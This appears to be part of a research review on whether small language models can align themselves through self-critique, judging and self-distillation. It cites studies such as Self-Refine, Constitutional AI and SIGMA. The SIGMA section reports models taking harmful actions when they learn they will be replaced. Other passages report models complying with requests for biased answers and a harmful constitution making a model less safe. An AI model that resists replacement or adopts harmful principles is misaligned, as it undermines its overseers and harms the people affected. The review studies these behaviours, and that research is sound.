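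A model may be able to judge, criticise or repair answers without being able to do all three. It might choose the right summary without being able to explain why, or write a correct critique and then fail to act on it, as Llama-3.1-8B often did with harmful answers. AI feedback only requires a model to choose between answers, while the supervised stage of Constitutional AI requires it to criticise and repair them.

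### Flaws that models detect but do not describe

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI measured all three abilities in the same models. They fine-tuned five pretrained models on human examples of writing a summary, judging whether it has a flaw, criticising it and revising it. The models had different pretraining data, so the researchers ranked them by error on the fine-tuning task instead of parameter count.

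Human raters judged larger models' critiques of their own summaries to be more helpful, even though those summaries were harder to fault. People found nothing to criticise in over 30% of the best models' summaries, compared with less than 15% of the worst models'.

To compare judging with criticising, Saunders and colleagues had each model write two summaries, then chose between them in two ways. In the first, they used the model's own estimate of how likely each summary was to contain a flaw. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each summary, people rated how serious the criticism was, and they chose the summary with the less serious criticism. Choosing by the model's estimates gave better summaries than choosing by its critiques, even though people had helped the second method by discounting invalid critiques. The difference was about the same at every scale.

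Saunders and colleagues take this as a sign that models have relevant knowledge they leave out of their critiques. They also suggest that a model might detect flawed answers partly from writing style, without identifying the flaw. The result depends on the task, and critiques were the better way to select answers for addition and reading comprehension.

Repair depended heavily on scale. Large models improved their summaries by revising them, with or without a written critique, while revision had little or no effect in small models. Models in this test could keep the original summary if they rated it above the revision. Without that option, small models did exceptionally badly at revising from critiques. Constitutional AI has no such option, so if a model is bad at repair, its failed revisions go straight into the training data.

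Even large models did not clearly need the written critique. Revising from a critique beat revising directly only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. Having the model write several new summaries and pick the best worked about as well, for about the same amount of computation.

All of these models had learned from human-written critiques, so the results show what models of each size can do after that training, not what a base model can do without it.

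### Do larger models recognise their own mistakes?

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They had each model answer questions in areas such as trivia, arithmetic and programming, then showed it its own answer and asked whether that answer was true or false. They used the probability the model gave to "true" as its estimate of the chance that the answer was right.

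These estimates improved with model size in almost all cases. Answers that a model rated above 50% were correct more often than its answers overall, and this difference, a form of the generation-verification gap, grew with size. Kadavath and colleagues conclude that judging improves faster than answering as models grow. Song and colleagues later found no clear trend with model size in the absolute gap on school mathematics, so the pattern may not hold for every task and model family.

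Two other findings complicate the idea that small models fail because they judge badly. Small models' answers were easier for models of every size to classify as right or wrong, so a small model judging its own answers at least has an easier task. Models were also worse at rejecting every option than at choosing among them. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced one option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply, and even the 52B model avoided that option. Preference training avoids this weakness because it only requires a model to pick the better of two answers.

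Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They collected about 3,000 answers from PaLM 2 base models to questions on mathematics, programming and common misconceptions. Models then had to analyse each answer and judge whether it was correct. Small and medium-sized base models from the PaLM 2, LLaMA and Llama 2 families did about as well as random guessing. PaLM 2 Large did clearly better on mathematics and misconceptions but scored only 54% on programming.

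Self-critique was harder still, and its difficulty depended on the kind of mistake. In one question, a customer buys two packs of four razors at $4 a pack, with a buy-one-get-one-free offer and a $2 coupon, and the task is to find the price of each razor. PaLM 2 Large included the price of both packs and answered 75 cents. When asked to check this answer, the same model accounted for the free pack and corrected the price to 25 cents. On mathematics questions like this, self-critique improved with model size.

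On questions about misconceptions, self-critique stayed close to chance at every model size. Luo and colleagues suggest that a model can catch a slip in reasoning by checking again, but the false belief behind a wrong answer will also make that answer look right. If so, more careful checking won't stop a model from approving its own false beliefs in its training data.

The near-chance results probably understate how useful small judges can be. Luo and colleagues selected convincing wrong answers and questions on which models hesitated, and they scored only the final verdict. A model that called every answer correct would score about 50%, even if it consistently gave good answers a higher probability of being correct than bad ones. Those probabilities could still help to rank answers for training. On unselected mathematics answers, Song and colleagues found positive gaps for several base models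 of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

However, Luo and colleagues found that models made more mistakes when judging answers to questions they were uncertain about, which is where judging could have helped most. Self-checking still helped slightly when PaLM 2 wrote 64 answers to each school mathematics problem. Taking the most common answer gave 91.3% accuracy, and first discarding the answers that the model judged wrong raised this to 92.7%.

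### Correcting a mistake without being told about it

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could improve their answers using their own feedback, without further training. A model wrote an answer, then commented on it and revised it for up to four rounds. The main tests used GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, which had already learned to follow instructions.

The method worked well when an answer could be better or worse in many ways. On a task that required writing a sentence with up to 30 given concepts, GPT-4's score rose from 15% to 45%. In mathematics, GPT-4's score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%, and GPT-3.5's did not improve.

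The mathematics results were poor because the models did not detect their mistakes. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. When an outside source identified which answers were wrong, the gains rose to 5 points or more. The models could therefore fix some errors they had missed.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) also found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes did worse after trying. These results describe models from 2023. Recent reasoning models do much of their checking while they work out an answer, and they solve far harder problems. But the finding still matters for small models, because it shows that a model can be good at answering questions and fixing mistakes but bad at noticing mistakes.

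In *Self-Refine*, GPT-4, the strongest model, gained the most from its own feedback on five of the seven tasks. GPT-3.5 still improved on every task except mathematics.

### Inaccurate critiques that still led to better answers

Bai and colleagues tested whether Constitutional AI needs critiques. In one version, the model criticised its answer and then revised it. In the other, it received only the instruction to revise. A 52B preference model trained on human judgments of harmlessness scored both sets of revisions.

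Critiques helped small models noticeably but large ones only slightly. If small models failed because they could not criticise answers, critiques would probably have helped large models more.

Accuracy was not essential either, since the 52B model's revisions generally reduced harm despite its often inaccurate critiques.

The instructions probably explain much of this. The prompts were designed to provoke harmful answers, so most first answers had something wrong with them. The instructions told the model to find and remove harm, so it did not have to work out whether an answer had a fault or what kind of fault to look for. In mathematics, *Self-Refine* failed at detecting faults. A critique might also help a small model just by adding text about harm before the revision, even if the details are wrong. Bai and colleagues did not test this, but they could have given the model critiques written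 for other answers.

Saunders and colleagues found almost the reverse. Their small models gained little from revising, with or without critiques. The difference in tasks may explain this, because a summary can leave out many different details, and no general instruction can specify which one is missing.

The comparison by Bai and colleagues also measures only harmlessness. A vaguer answer can be less harmful without being better, and as the model revised its answers further, harmlessness scores rose while helpfulness scores fell. The small models in the comparison were helpful RLHF models, not base models.

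### Why did the smallest GPT-4.1 model gain the most?

*Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports another case in which a smaller model benefited more. Its method also works without training. A model answers a request with a constitution in the prompt, then scores its answer from 1 to 5 on each principle. If any score is below 3, it critiques and revises the answer.

Bell and colleagues tried this with three sizes of GPT-4.1 and a constitution of 12 principles. GPT-4.1 itself scored the answers from 1 to 5. The last column of the table shows each gain as a fraction of the largest gain possible, which is 5 minus the starting score.

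| Model | Constitution in the prompt | After Reflect | Gain | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4.854 | 4.927 | 0.073 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 4.554 | 4.652 | 0.098 | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 4.096 | 4.606 | 0.510 | 56% |

Nano, the smallest model, gained five times as much as Mini and seven times as much as the full GPT-4.1, but it also started with the most room to improve. As a share of the possible gain, its improvement was close to the full model's, and there is no clear trend with size. This suggests that Nano could use self-criticism about as well as GPT-4.1 could, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that small models cannot criticise themselves.

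Results from other model families are less favourable to small models. Bell and colleagues also tested Claude Haiku 3.5 and the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B on two sets of prompts, each with its own constitution. Mistral achieved 9% and 21% of its possible gain, GPT-4.1 Mini achieved 22% and 48%, and Claude Haiku achieved 60% and 44%.

Many of the faults in these tests were also easy to find. The constitutions included unusual rules, such as using gentle humour or mentioning major events in American history. In one example, Mistral-7B gave a parent advice about children's chores, scored its answer 1 out of 5 for American history, and then added a reference to the Great Depression. A missing reference to history is much easier to notice than a subtle harm or a false belief. Bell and colleagues also warn that the GPT-4.1 judge probably favours answers that address each principle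 explicitly.

Extensive earlier training probably explains part of Nano's success. All the models were instruction-tuned, and general practice in following instructions could make it easier to score and revise an answer under any rule, even though Nano was unlikely to be repeating familiar rules. Bell and colleagues chose principles they did not expect the models to have been trained on. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) gives some evidence that training can make up for size. Larger models were better at recognising the limits of their knowledge, but instruction-tuned Vicuna-13B outperformed the base model LLaMA-65B.

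Measuring how much of Nano's gain came from earlier training would require running the method on a base model and an instruction-tuned model of the same size. Bell and colleagues used no base models, so their results do not show whether a small base model could criticise itself this well.

Bell and colleagues did test whether a model could learn from its own revisions. After fine-tuning on 1,664 of them, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 4.60 without the constitution in its prompt, up from 1.68. Self-distillation worked well, but the critiques may have contributed little, because the same model had already scored 4.55 before any critique when the constitution was in its prompt. When they used DPO to train the model to prefer its revisions to its first answers, it reached only 1.70, although they also used a much lower learning rate.

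### How good are small judges now?

Recent work shows that training can greatly improve a judge without making it larger. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek and Tsinghua University trained a judge to write its own principles for each request, use them to criticise the answers, and score each answer from 1 to 10. They called this method Self-Principled Critique Tuning (SPCT).

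To train a judge, Liu and colleagues first had a model judge the same answers many times. They kept the attempts that agreed with known preferences, discarded cases that the model always got right, and fine-tuned the judge on the remaining attempts. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when the judge scored the preferred answer highest and −1 otherwise.

The trained judge can also vote by scoring the same answers up to 32 times, with new principles and critiques each time, and adding up the scores. A second model can filter out the judgments that look unreliable. The table shows how often each judge picked the best answer on the Reward Bench test and on average across four tests.

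| Judge | Reward Bench | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM 8B, which gives scores without critiques | 90.4% | 69.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 84.1% | 69.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.7% | 71.3% |
| SPCT judge, 27B, one judgment | 86.0% | 69.9% |
| SPCT judge, 27B, 32 votes | 88.5% | 71.0% |
| SPCT judge, 27B, 32 votes with filtering | 90.4% | 72.8% |

With 32 votes, the 27B judge did about as well on Reward Bench as a 671B model trained for the same task. An 8B reward model matched a 70B assistant on average without writing any critiques, though it did worse on some tests. A small model can therefore learn to choose between answers without learning to explain its choices.

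Extended reasoning did not make up for a lack of this training. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, did worse on a sample of 300 Reward Bench questions than a 236B judge that had only been through the fine-tuning stage. The 7B reasoning model that judged safety at close to chance is another example.

Weaker judges may struggle partly because they have trouble deciding what to look for. On difficult chat questions, an untrained 27B Gemma judge picked the right answer 59.1% of the time. When it wrote its own principles before judging, accuracy rose to 64.0%. It reached 68.0% with principles written by GPT-4o, which Liu and colleagues filtered to keep only those that had led to correct judgments. GPT-4o gained less than two points from the same filtered principles. The filtering used the correct answers, so the 68.0% is higher than it would be in practice, but the larger gain for the weaker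 judge suggests that good principles can make up for some lack of judgment.

SPCT needs a large set of known preferences, so a base model can't use it to align itself without help. The smallest judge that Liu and colleagues trained also had 16 billion parameters. But their results suggest that small models judge poorly partly because they lack training. For self-alignment, a modest amount of labelled data might therefore be more useful than a larger base model.

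### Judging, criticising or repairing?

The evidence points most strongly to judging, and in particular to noticing an error without being told there might be one. In *Self-Refine*, models that had failed to improve their answers to mathematics problems did improve them once they were told which were wrong. Large models can have this weakness too. PaLM 2 Large was close to chance when it judged its own answers about misconceptions.

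The ability to criticise answers seems to matter least. Wrong critiques still led to less harmful answers, and reward models can pick good answers without writing critiques. SAMI improved a 7B base model without asking it for judgments or critiques.

For the smallest models, the ability to correct answers may be a more basic limit than the ability to judge them. Before any further training, Qwen3-0.6B corrected only about one in ten of its wrong answers after being told they were wrong, so a better judge would have helped it very little. Researchers could test which limit matters more by giving small base models accurate critiques written by people. If the models' revisions improved greatly, poor judgment would be the main obstacle. Otherwise, the models would need to get better at using feedback before better feedback could help them.

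## Is the limit the ability to follow a written principle?

If a model gains nothing from a correct critique, the reason may be that text in its prompt generally has little effect on its answers. Self-alignment depends on written principles changing what a model writes, because if they barely do, the model can learn little from its own answers. Results from base models in 2021 and recent work on self-distillation support this explanation. But instruction tuning can strengthen a prompt's effect without making the model larger, so the limit doesn't depend on size alone.

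### How much a prompt can teach

The engraving stage of Self-Align trains a model to answer without the principles as it answered with them. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, had already described this kind of training under the name context distillation. Applied to principles, their formula is

loss = sum over answers of P(answer) × log [P(answer) / Q(answer)]

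P is the original model with the principles in its prompt, and it stays fixed. Q is the model being trained, which starts as a copy of the original and never has the principles in its prompt. The sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are and is zero when they are identical. Training reduces it by moving Q towards P. Self-Align uses answers sampled from the prompted model instead of its probabilities, but with enough samples the target is the same.

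Fine-tuning a model on the text of a prompt differs from distilling the prompt into it. In an example from Askell and colleagues, a model with the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on that list does not predict 64 straight away, though it follows the counting pattern once a sequence has begun. Similarly, fine-tuning on a constitution mainly trains a model to predict that kind of document, while distillation trains it to answer as if the constitution were in its prompt.

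The formula implies a ceiling. Suppose a base model refuses 10% of a set of dangerous requests, and every answer is either a refusal or a harmful reply. The table shows four possible effects of putting principles in the prompt.

| Effect of the principles | Refusals without them | Refusals with them | Divergence before training | Refusals after perfect training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 10% | 80% | 1.36 | 80% |
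| Moderate | 10% | 30% | 0.15 | 30% |
| Very weak | 10% | 12% | 0.002 | 12% |
| Confusing | 10% | 5% | 0.02 | 5% |

In the first row, the divergence is 0.8 × log(0.8 / 0.1) + 0.2 × log(0.2 / 0.9), or 1.66 − 0.30 = 1.36. In the third row, even perfect training adds only two points, and more data or longer training would not add any more. The last row describes a model that a long prompt confuses. Its divergence is larger than in the third row, but training makes the model worse, because divergence measures how large a change is, not whether it is an improvement.

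Selecting among the answers can raise this ceiling. Suppose the model on which the principles have a very weak effect also judges its own answers, accepting 80% of refusals and 40% of harmful replies. Out of 1,000 answers, it keeps 96 of the 120 refusals and 352 of the 880 harmful replies, so refusals make up 21% of the training data instead of 12%. A model that judges well enough can therefore make up for some insensitivity to principles. The strict form of the hypothesis, that self-alignment teaches only the change the principles already cause, applies to plain self-distillation, which doesn't include this selection step.

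### Prompted base models in 2021

Askell and colleagues measured the effect of a prompt on seven base models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The results are old but unusually relevant, because the models had no instruction tuning. The prompt consisted of 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, between a person and a polite, helpful and accurate assistant.

The prompt made small models worse at some tasks. On two programming tests of models fine-tuned on Python code, the smaller models wrote significantly fewer correct programs with the prompt than without it, while the 13B and 52B models wrote noticeably more. Askell and colleagues suggest that the prompt confused the smaller models.

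The prompt also had more effect on the behaviour of large models. On about 200 comparisons of helpful, honest and harmless answers, accuracy rose faster with model size when the prompt was present. Harmlessness improved too, even though none of the conversations in the prompt showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request. When the models continued toxic text, the prompt made their continuations less toxic, and the reduction became larger at about 12 billion parameters. This is partly because larger models wrote more toxic text without the prompt, so there was more toxicity to remove.

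Moving the behaviour into the weights was the easier part. Distilled models produced about as little toxic text as prompted ones, and people who talked to both preferred the prompted version in only about 53% of comparisons. If distillation loses so little, a small model that benefits less from it was probably less affected by the prompt in the first place.

The experiment's prompt contained examples but no written principles, while Self-Align used both. Imitating a conversation may be easier for a base model than applying a rule, so the experiment provides only limited evidence about self-alignment today.

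Newer models are also trained with much more compute for their size. Every model in the experiment was trained on 400 billion tokens, so the 13B model used about 3.1 × 10²² operations in pretraining, less than half as many as Llama 2 7B. Even the 52B model used only about a sixth as many as Llama 3 8B. If sensitivity to a prompt depends on pretraining compute, a recent 8B base model should respond at least as well as the largest model in the experiment.

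### Where the 22B figure comes from

The best-known threshold for following a moral principle is 22 billion parameters. It comes from *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023), which tested models of eight sizes, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained with RLHF to be helpful. "Moral self-correction" here means giving a less harmful answer when the prompt asks for one. The model does not have to find a fault in an earlier answer.

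The first of three tasks used BBQ, a set of 58,492 questions about stereotypes. In one, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab on Uber, and the model has to say which of them was not comfortable using the phone. The text doesn't reveal this, so the correct answer is that it can't be determined. A bias score of 1 means every answer follows the stereotype, and 0 means no bias. In the second task, Winogender, the model fills in a pronoun for someone in a given occupation, such as a nurse. Ganguli and colleagues measured the correlation between the model's use of female pronouns and the share of women in each occupation. For the third, they wrote descriptions of law students and asked the model whether a professor should admit each student to a class, changing only the student's race from Black to white.

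Each question came in three versions. The first was the question alone, and the second added a plain request, such as one to make sure the answer "is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes". In the third, the model also wrote out how it might avoid bias before answering.

| Task | Without the request | With the request | Size at which it had an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Bias near 0 below 22B, then rising to about 0.20 | At 175B, bias 43% lower, or 84% lower with written reasoning | 22B |
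| Winogender | Correlation of about 0.6 at every size | Lower correlation, reaching about 0 at 175B with written reasoning | 22B |
| Law class | No racial gap below 52B; at 52B, Black students about 15 points less likely to be admitted | At 52B, Black students about 5 points more likely to be admitted | 52B |

The BBQ and law class results are weak evidence of a threshold in following principles. Below 22B, the models' bias score on BBQ was near zero, so there was almost no bias for a request to reduce. The same applies to the law class below 52B. The bias appeared at those sizes, but the ability to correct it may have existed in smaller models, where these tests couldn't detect it.

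Winogender is the better test because, without the request, the correlation between a model's pronouns and occupational statistics was about the same at every size. The request made no difference up to 13B and reduced the correlation from 22B upwards. Large models also followed the opposite request. When told the actual share of women in an occupation and asked to match it, the 175B model chose pronouns with a correlation close to 1. Such a model has clearly learned to act on whichever written standard it is given.

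More RLHF changed how a model responded even though its size stayed the same. After 50 steps, the 175B model was still 15 points less likely to admit Black students than white students when asked to be fair and ignore race. After about 600 steps it treated the two groups equally. After 1,000 it was 10 points more likely to admit Black students, which did not follow the request any better. Distilling those last answers would have taught the model to overcorrect.

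Ganguli and colleagues suggest fine-tuning models on the answers they give when given such requests, so that the requests are no longer needed. This would be self-distillation, but Ganguli and colleagues did not try it.

### Moral self-correction at 3.8B

Two years later, a much smaller model passed similar tests. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction*, tested seven models with 355 million to 70 billion parameters on Winogender and on four categories of BBQ. A request to avoid stereotypes helped every model with 3.8 billion parameters or more. It either had no effect on a model with 1 billion parameters or made it worse. Two versions of GPT-2, with 355 and 774 million parameters, could not answer in the right format.

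The 3.8B model was Phi-3, which Microsoft had instruction-tuned and trained for safety. On BBQ it did better than all three Llama 2 models in the experiment, including the 70B one, with or without the request. Liu and colleagues credit the safety training.

The requests also ranged from the vaguest, which asked for an answer without gender stereotyping, to the most specific, which told the model to use the pronoun "they", the answer scored as fair. With that instruction, every model from 3.8B upwards scored perfectly, but the smaller models still did not. A model that has been told the answer doesn't need to understand stereotypes, so the smallest models failed at least partly because they had trouble following instructions. More specific requests improved the results further for the 3.8B and 7B models, whereas the 70B model was already nearly unbiased. Clearer principles may therefore help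 small models more than large ones.

A model that follows principles well enough to align itself with a good constitution may align itself just as readily with a harmful one. Liu and colleagues also asked the models to give biased answers, and the 7B and 70B models became less fair on every task. Phi-3 and the 13B model complied on only some tasks.

These results rule out 22B as a general minimum, but they don't establish 3.8B as the minimum either. Liu and colleagues tested no model between 1B and 3.8B, and their models came from four families with different training data. GPT-2 is a base model from 2019, so its failure could come from its age, its size or its lack of instruction tuning. The 22B figure is only a result for one family of models from 2023, with one method of tuning, on a task where the starting bias happened to be the same at every size.

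Success on these tests also doesn't require moral understanding. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) argues, based on models' behaviour and internal activity, that models are not morally sensitive and can't use outside feedback effectively when correcting themselves. Self-distillation only requires that a principle change the answers in the right direction. However, a model that has only learned to write "they" after a request about gender would pass Winogender but apply the principle badly in a situation that looked different.

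### Self-distillation at different sizes in 2026

The research on moral self-correction measured the effect of a prompt but did not train models on the results. Two related papers from January 2026 did both, although their prompts contained more information than a constitution does.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, gave a model a question and an expert's answer and asked it to respond in its own words. This prompted model was the teacher, and the same model given only the question was the student. The student wrote a response, and training moved its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. Because the student learns from its own text instead of the teacher's, training can correct mistakes that the student actually makes.

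On a test of choosing the right software tool, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of problems alone and 100% with the expert's answer in its prompt. The divergence between the prompted and unprompted model was 0.68, roughly midway between the strong and moderate effects in the example above. Ordinary fine-tuning on the experts' answers moved the model almost twice as far from its starting point (1.26) and damaged its other abilities more.

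On undergraduate chemistry questions, a 3B Qwen2.5 model did worse with self-distillation than with ordinary fine-tuning on the same expert answers. Self-distillation did better by four points at 7B and by seven at 14B. Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that the 3B model was too weak at in-context learning to be a useful teacher. It learned less by copying itself than by copying the expert, but this comparison doesn't show that self-distillation made it worse than it was before training.

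*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) puts feedback in the teacher's prompt instead of an expert's answer. In its simplest example, the model writes a function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." With this sentence in its prompt, Qwen3-8B rereads its code and gives a lower probability to the part that includes n. Training then makes the model less likely to write that part when the feedback is absent. The example is close to what self-alignment requires, because the model has to use one short instruction to change the right words in an answer and leave the rest alone.

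In the main experiments, the model wrote code for competitive programming problems, and the feedback came from running that code. The prompt included error messages and, where the model had solved the problem in another attempt, its own correct solution. Qwen3-8B solved 48.8% of the problems after self-distillation, compared with 41.2% after GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning in which the only feedback is whether each attempt passed. The advantage was smaller in smaller models and slight for Qwen3-0.6B. In the older Qwen2.5 family, self-distillation beat GRPO at 7B but did worse at 1.5B.

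In Hübotter and colleagues' results, this ability to learn from feedback increases gradually across the Qwen3 models, although they describe it as emergent. Mixing in the plain pass-or-fail reward helped the 0.6B model significantly and slightly held back the stronger ones. One would expect this if small models extract less reliable lessons from a prompt and so benefit more from a simple outside signal.

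The same experiments are also the best evidence against a strict ceiling. Before training, Qwen3-8B solved 42.5% of problems with feedback in its prompt. After training, it solved 48.3% without feedback, so the student outperformed its original teacher. One reason is that Hübotter and colleagues slowly updated the teacher during training, which improved it too. But the student reached 48.8% even when they kept the teacher's weights fixed.

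New information probably explains much of the rest. Each attempt put new test results in the teacher's prompt, and lessons from one problem could help with another. A constitution is the same for every answer and doesn't show whether a particular answer broke it. The ceiling should therefore constrain plain distillation from principles more than distillation from test results, though nobody has compared the two directly.

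A second experiment shows that a prompt can be useful even when it does not produce a single good answer. Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on one hard problem at a time. On 15 of the 19 problems, the model never wrote a correct solution when they first prompted it with feedback. After repeated rounds of attempts, feedback and training, it solved each of the 19 in at least some runs. Sampling thousands of answers without training also solved most of the problems. Counting correct answers would have shown no effect of the prompt on those 15 problems, although the feedback was evidently shifting the probabilities of individual tokens in a useful direction.

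### SIGMA: a 27B model and a written specification

Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026), from Apple and Johns Hopkins University, returned to written principles in *SIGMA*. They start from a "model spec", a long constitution that gives reasons for its principles, with three chapters on being safe, ethical and helpful. The model being trained also invents the training scenarios, writes a marking scheme for each, checks them and grades the answers.

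For the supervised version of SIGMA, the model wrote 16 answers to each prompt with the spec in the prompt. It kept only the answers it judged to follow every section of the spec, and from those chose the one that scored highest on the marking scheme. Zhang and colleagues then removed the spec from the prompt and fine-tuned the model on the chosen answers and the reasoning behind them.

They compared this with two simpler methods. In plain self-distillation, which followed an approach called deliberative alignment, the model wrote one answer per prompt with the spec in view and trained on the unfiltered answers. In the critique and revision stage of Constitutional AI, the model first answered without the spec and then used it to revise. The table shows how often the model took a harmful action when it was running a company's email and learned that it was about to be replaced. It also shows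 scores for using software tools to carry out harmful tasks and similar harmless ones.

| Training | Harmful actions when facing replacement | Harmful tasks (lower is better) | Harmless tasks (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 22.6 | 76.6 |
| Critique and revision | 35.3% | 26.0 | 78.3 |
| Plain self-distillation | 11.6% | 15.5 | 71.8 |
| SIGMA, supervised version | 3.8% | 14.8 | 76.7 |

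Plain self-distillation, which used simpler prompts and no judging, achieved about nine tenths of SIGMA's reduction in harmful actions. Zhang and colleagues had planned to filter the model's answers, but in a trial every answer written with the spec in view already passed the model's own check. For a model like this, the principles change the answers so much that a judge has little left to do, at least by the model's own standards. SIGMA's extra steps mattered more for helpfulness, since plain self-distillation lowered the score on harmless tasks by about five points.

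Changing the spec changed what the model learned, as the hypothesis predicts. A spec with only the safety principles reduced misbehaviour the most but lowered the score on harmless tasks from 76.6 to 66.8. A spec that listed the principles' headings without explanations worked less well than the full text.

Much of what the model learned was a habit of reasoning about the spec. It sometimes recited clauses word for word, even though the spec was no longer in the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues turned off its reasoning before answers, the rate of harmful actions rose from 3.8% to 38.4%, still well below the untrained model's 84.0% under the same conditions. Shenfeld and colleagues saw a cruder carry-over, in which student models began answers with phrases such as "Based on the text..." when there was no text. This could be a particular problem for small models that pick up a teacher's phrases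 more easily than its content.

SIGMA provides no evidence about a threshold, because Zhang and colleagues tested only one model, Qwen3.6-27B. They expect the method to work better with stronger models but did not test this. The model had already finished post-training, including training in reasoning, which they treat as a requirement of the method. A base model of the same size might respond to the spec much less.

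### Does instruction tuning remove the limit?

Instruction tuning seems to remove much of the limit for simple principles. GPT-4.1 Mini, for example, followed Bell and colleagues' unfamiliar constitution as soon as it was in the prompt, before any critique. Govande's work with Llama 3.1 8B comes closest to a comparison at a single size, and there only the instruction-tuned version's answers gave a strong enough signal for training.

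A base model can still be sensitive to principles, as SAMI's success with the base version of Mistral-7B shows. But SAMI sharpens the contrast between constitutions instead of just copying the prompted answers, so it may be able to use an effect too weak for plain self-distillation.

Tuning doesn't make small models equal to large ones either. Even after instruction tuning, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned less from feedback on its code than from a pass-or-fail reward. The difficulty of the task probably matters. Phi-3 could obey a request to avoid stereotypes at 3.8B parameters, but using an error message to repair a program takes more skill. A tuned model of a few billion parameters may be able to align itself with a rule about tone or pronouns but fail with a principle that requires it to work out who might be harmed.

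A model that trains on its own answers under written principles is aligning itself in the ordinary sense, whatever training it had before. But if it was first instruction-tuned, it is not aligning itself from scratch, which is what Sun and colleagues set out to achieve. Instruction tuning normally uses thousands of answers from people or a stronger model, so it brings back much of the outside help that self-alignment was meant to avoid.

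The content of the earlier tuning also matters. If it covered only everyday requests, such as summarising a letter, the model still has to work out what a principle about harm requires. Phi-3's safety training had probably already taught it to avoid stereotypes, so the request may have done little more than prompt behaviour it had already learned. Unusual rules, like those Bell and colleagues chose, are a better test of whether a model can follow a principle it was not trained on.

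A direct test would measure how much the same principles change the answers of base and instruction-tuned models from one family, at several sizes, before and after self-distillation. The measurement before self-distillation needs no training and would take very little compute. If the principles changed the answers of recent 8B base models as much as those of the tuned versions, plain Self-Align should be possible at that size. If only the tuned versions responded, a small base model's failure at self-alignment would be better explained by its lack of instruction tuning than by its lack of strength.

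## Is the limit what the model learned in pretraining?

A model can follow a principle about harm only if it already connects the word "harm" with the right answers. Self-alignment supplies little beyond the principles, so most of what the model needs to apply them has to come from pretraining. Small base models may fail because they learned too little in pretraining for self-alignment to bring out. Pretraining clearly sets a limit, especially on rare facts. But base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters know a good deal about correct answers and everyday morality that they don't show when simply asked. The content of the pretraining text also seems to matter, not only the model's size.

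### Values as a direction

If a model can improve by judging its own answers, it is not obvious why it would write a harmful answer that it can recognise as harmful. *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?* (Young, 2026) proposes the latent value hypothesis as an explanation. On this hypothesis, pretraining stores human values in the model's internal representations, but predicting ordinary text makes little use of them. A constitution leads the model to use these values when it judges answers, and training on the judgments then makes the values affect what it writes.

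A representation is a list of numbers that the model computes for a request and an answer, and one can picture it as a point in space. Young assumes that answers become steadily safer in one particular direction through this space:

safety = representation · v + noise

Here v is the direction of true safety. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, which measures how far the answer lies in that direction. The noise covers aspects of safety that the representation leaves out. Similarly, the base model tends to write answers that lie far along a second direction, w, and a judge with a constitution in its prompt prefers answers far along a third, c. Young shows that DPO training on the judge's preferences gives

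new writing direction = w + λc

where λ is larger if training allows the model to move further from its starting point. In the simplest case, a small amount of this training makes answers safer if c · v is positive and less safe if it is negative. The judge only has to favour safe answers on balance, which is much like the condition for a positive generation-verification gap.

In Young's two-dimensional example, the direction of safety is (1, 0), so the first number measures safety and the second measures everything else. The base model's writing direction is (0.1, 0.995), so safety has little influence on what it writes. A good constitution has the direction (0.95, 0.31) and a bad one has (−0.8, 0.6). The table shows the result of training with λ = 1. Its last column is for a hypothetical request with only two possible answers, a safe one at (1, 0) and a harmful one at (−1, 0).

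| Training | Writing direction | Chance of the safe answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.10, 0.995) | 55% |
| Good constitution | (1.05, 1.305) | 89% |
| Bad constitution | (−0.70, 1.595) | 20% |

The bad constitution leaves the model worse than it was before training. Young proves that such constitutions exist if the pretraining text included antisocial material and some prompt can bring out what the model learned from it. The proof relies mainly on the second condition, which is plausible because Liu, Xue and colleagues found that 7B and 70B models gave less fair answers when asked to. Young also warns that a harmful constitution could look innocent, for example by telling the model to be authentic or not to preach. Bai and colleagues rewrote their principles to discourage preaching, apparently with good results, so such a rule is not always harmful.

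The condition applies separately to each value in a constitution, so the same constitution can make a model safer but less helpful, as happened with Zhang's 8B model. The theory does not fit qualities such as formality or detail, because increasing them is an improvement only up to a point.

### Does the ceiling rise with size?

Young also argues that the quality of the model's representations puts a ceiling on self-alignment. The measure of quality, ρ, is the correlation between an answer's true safety and the best estimate that the representation allows. It is 1 if the representation captures safety perfectly and 0 if it contains nothing about safety. The claimed limit is

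shortfall from ideal training ≥ (1 − ρ) × σ / √π

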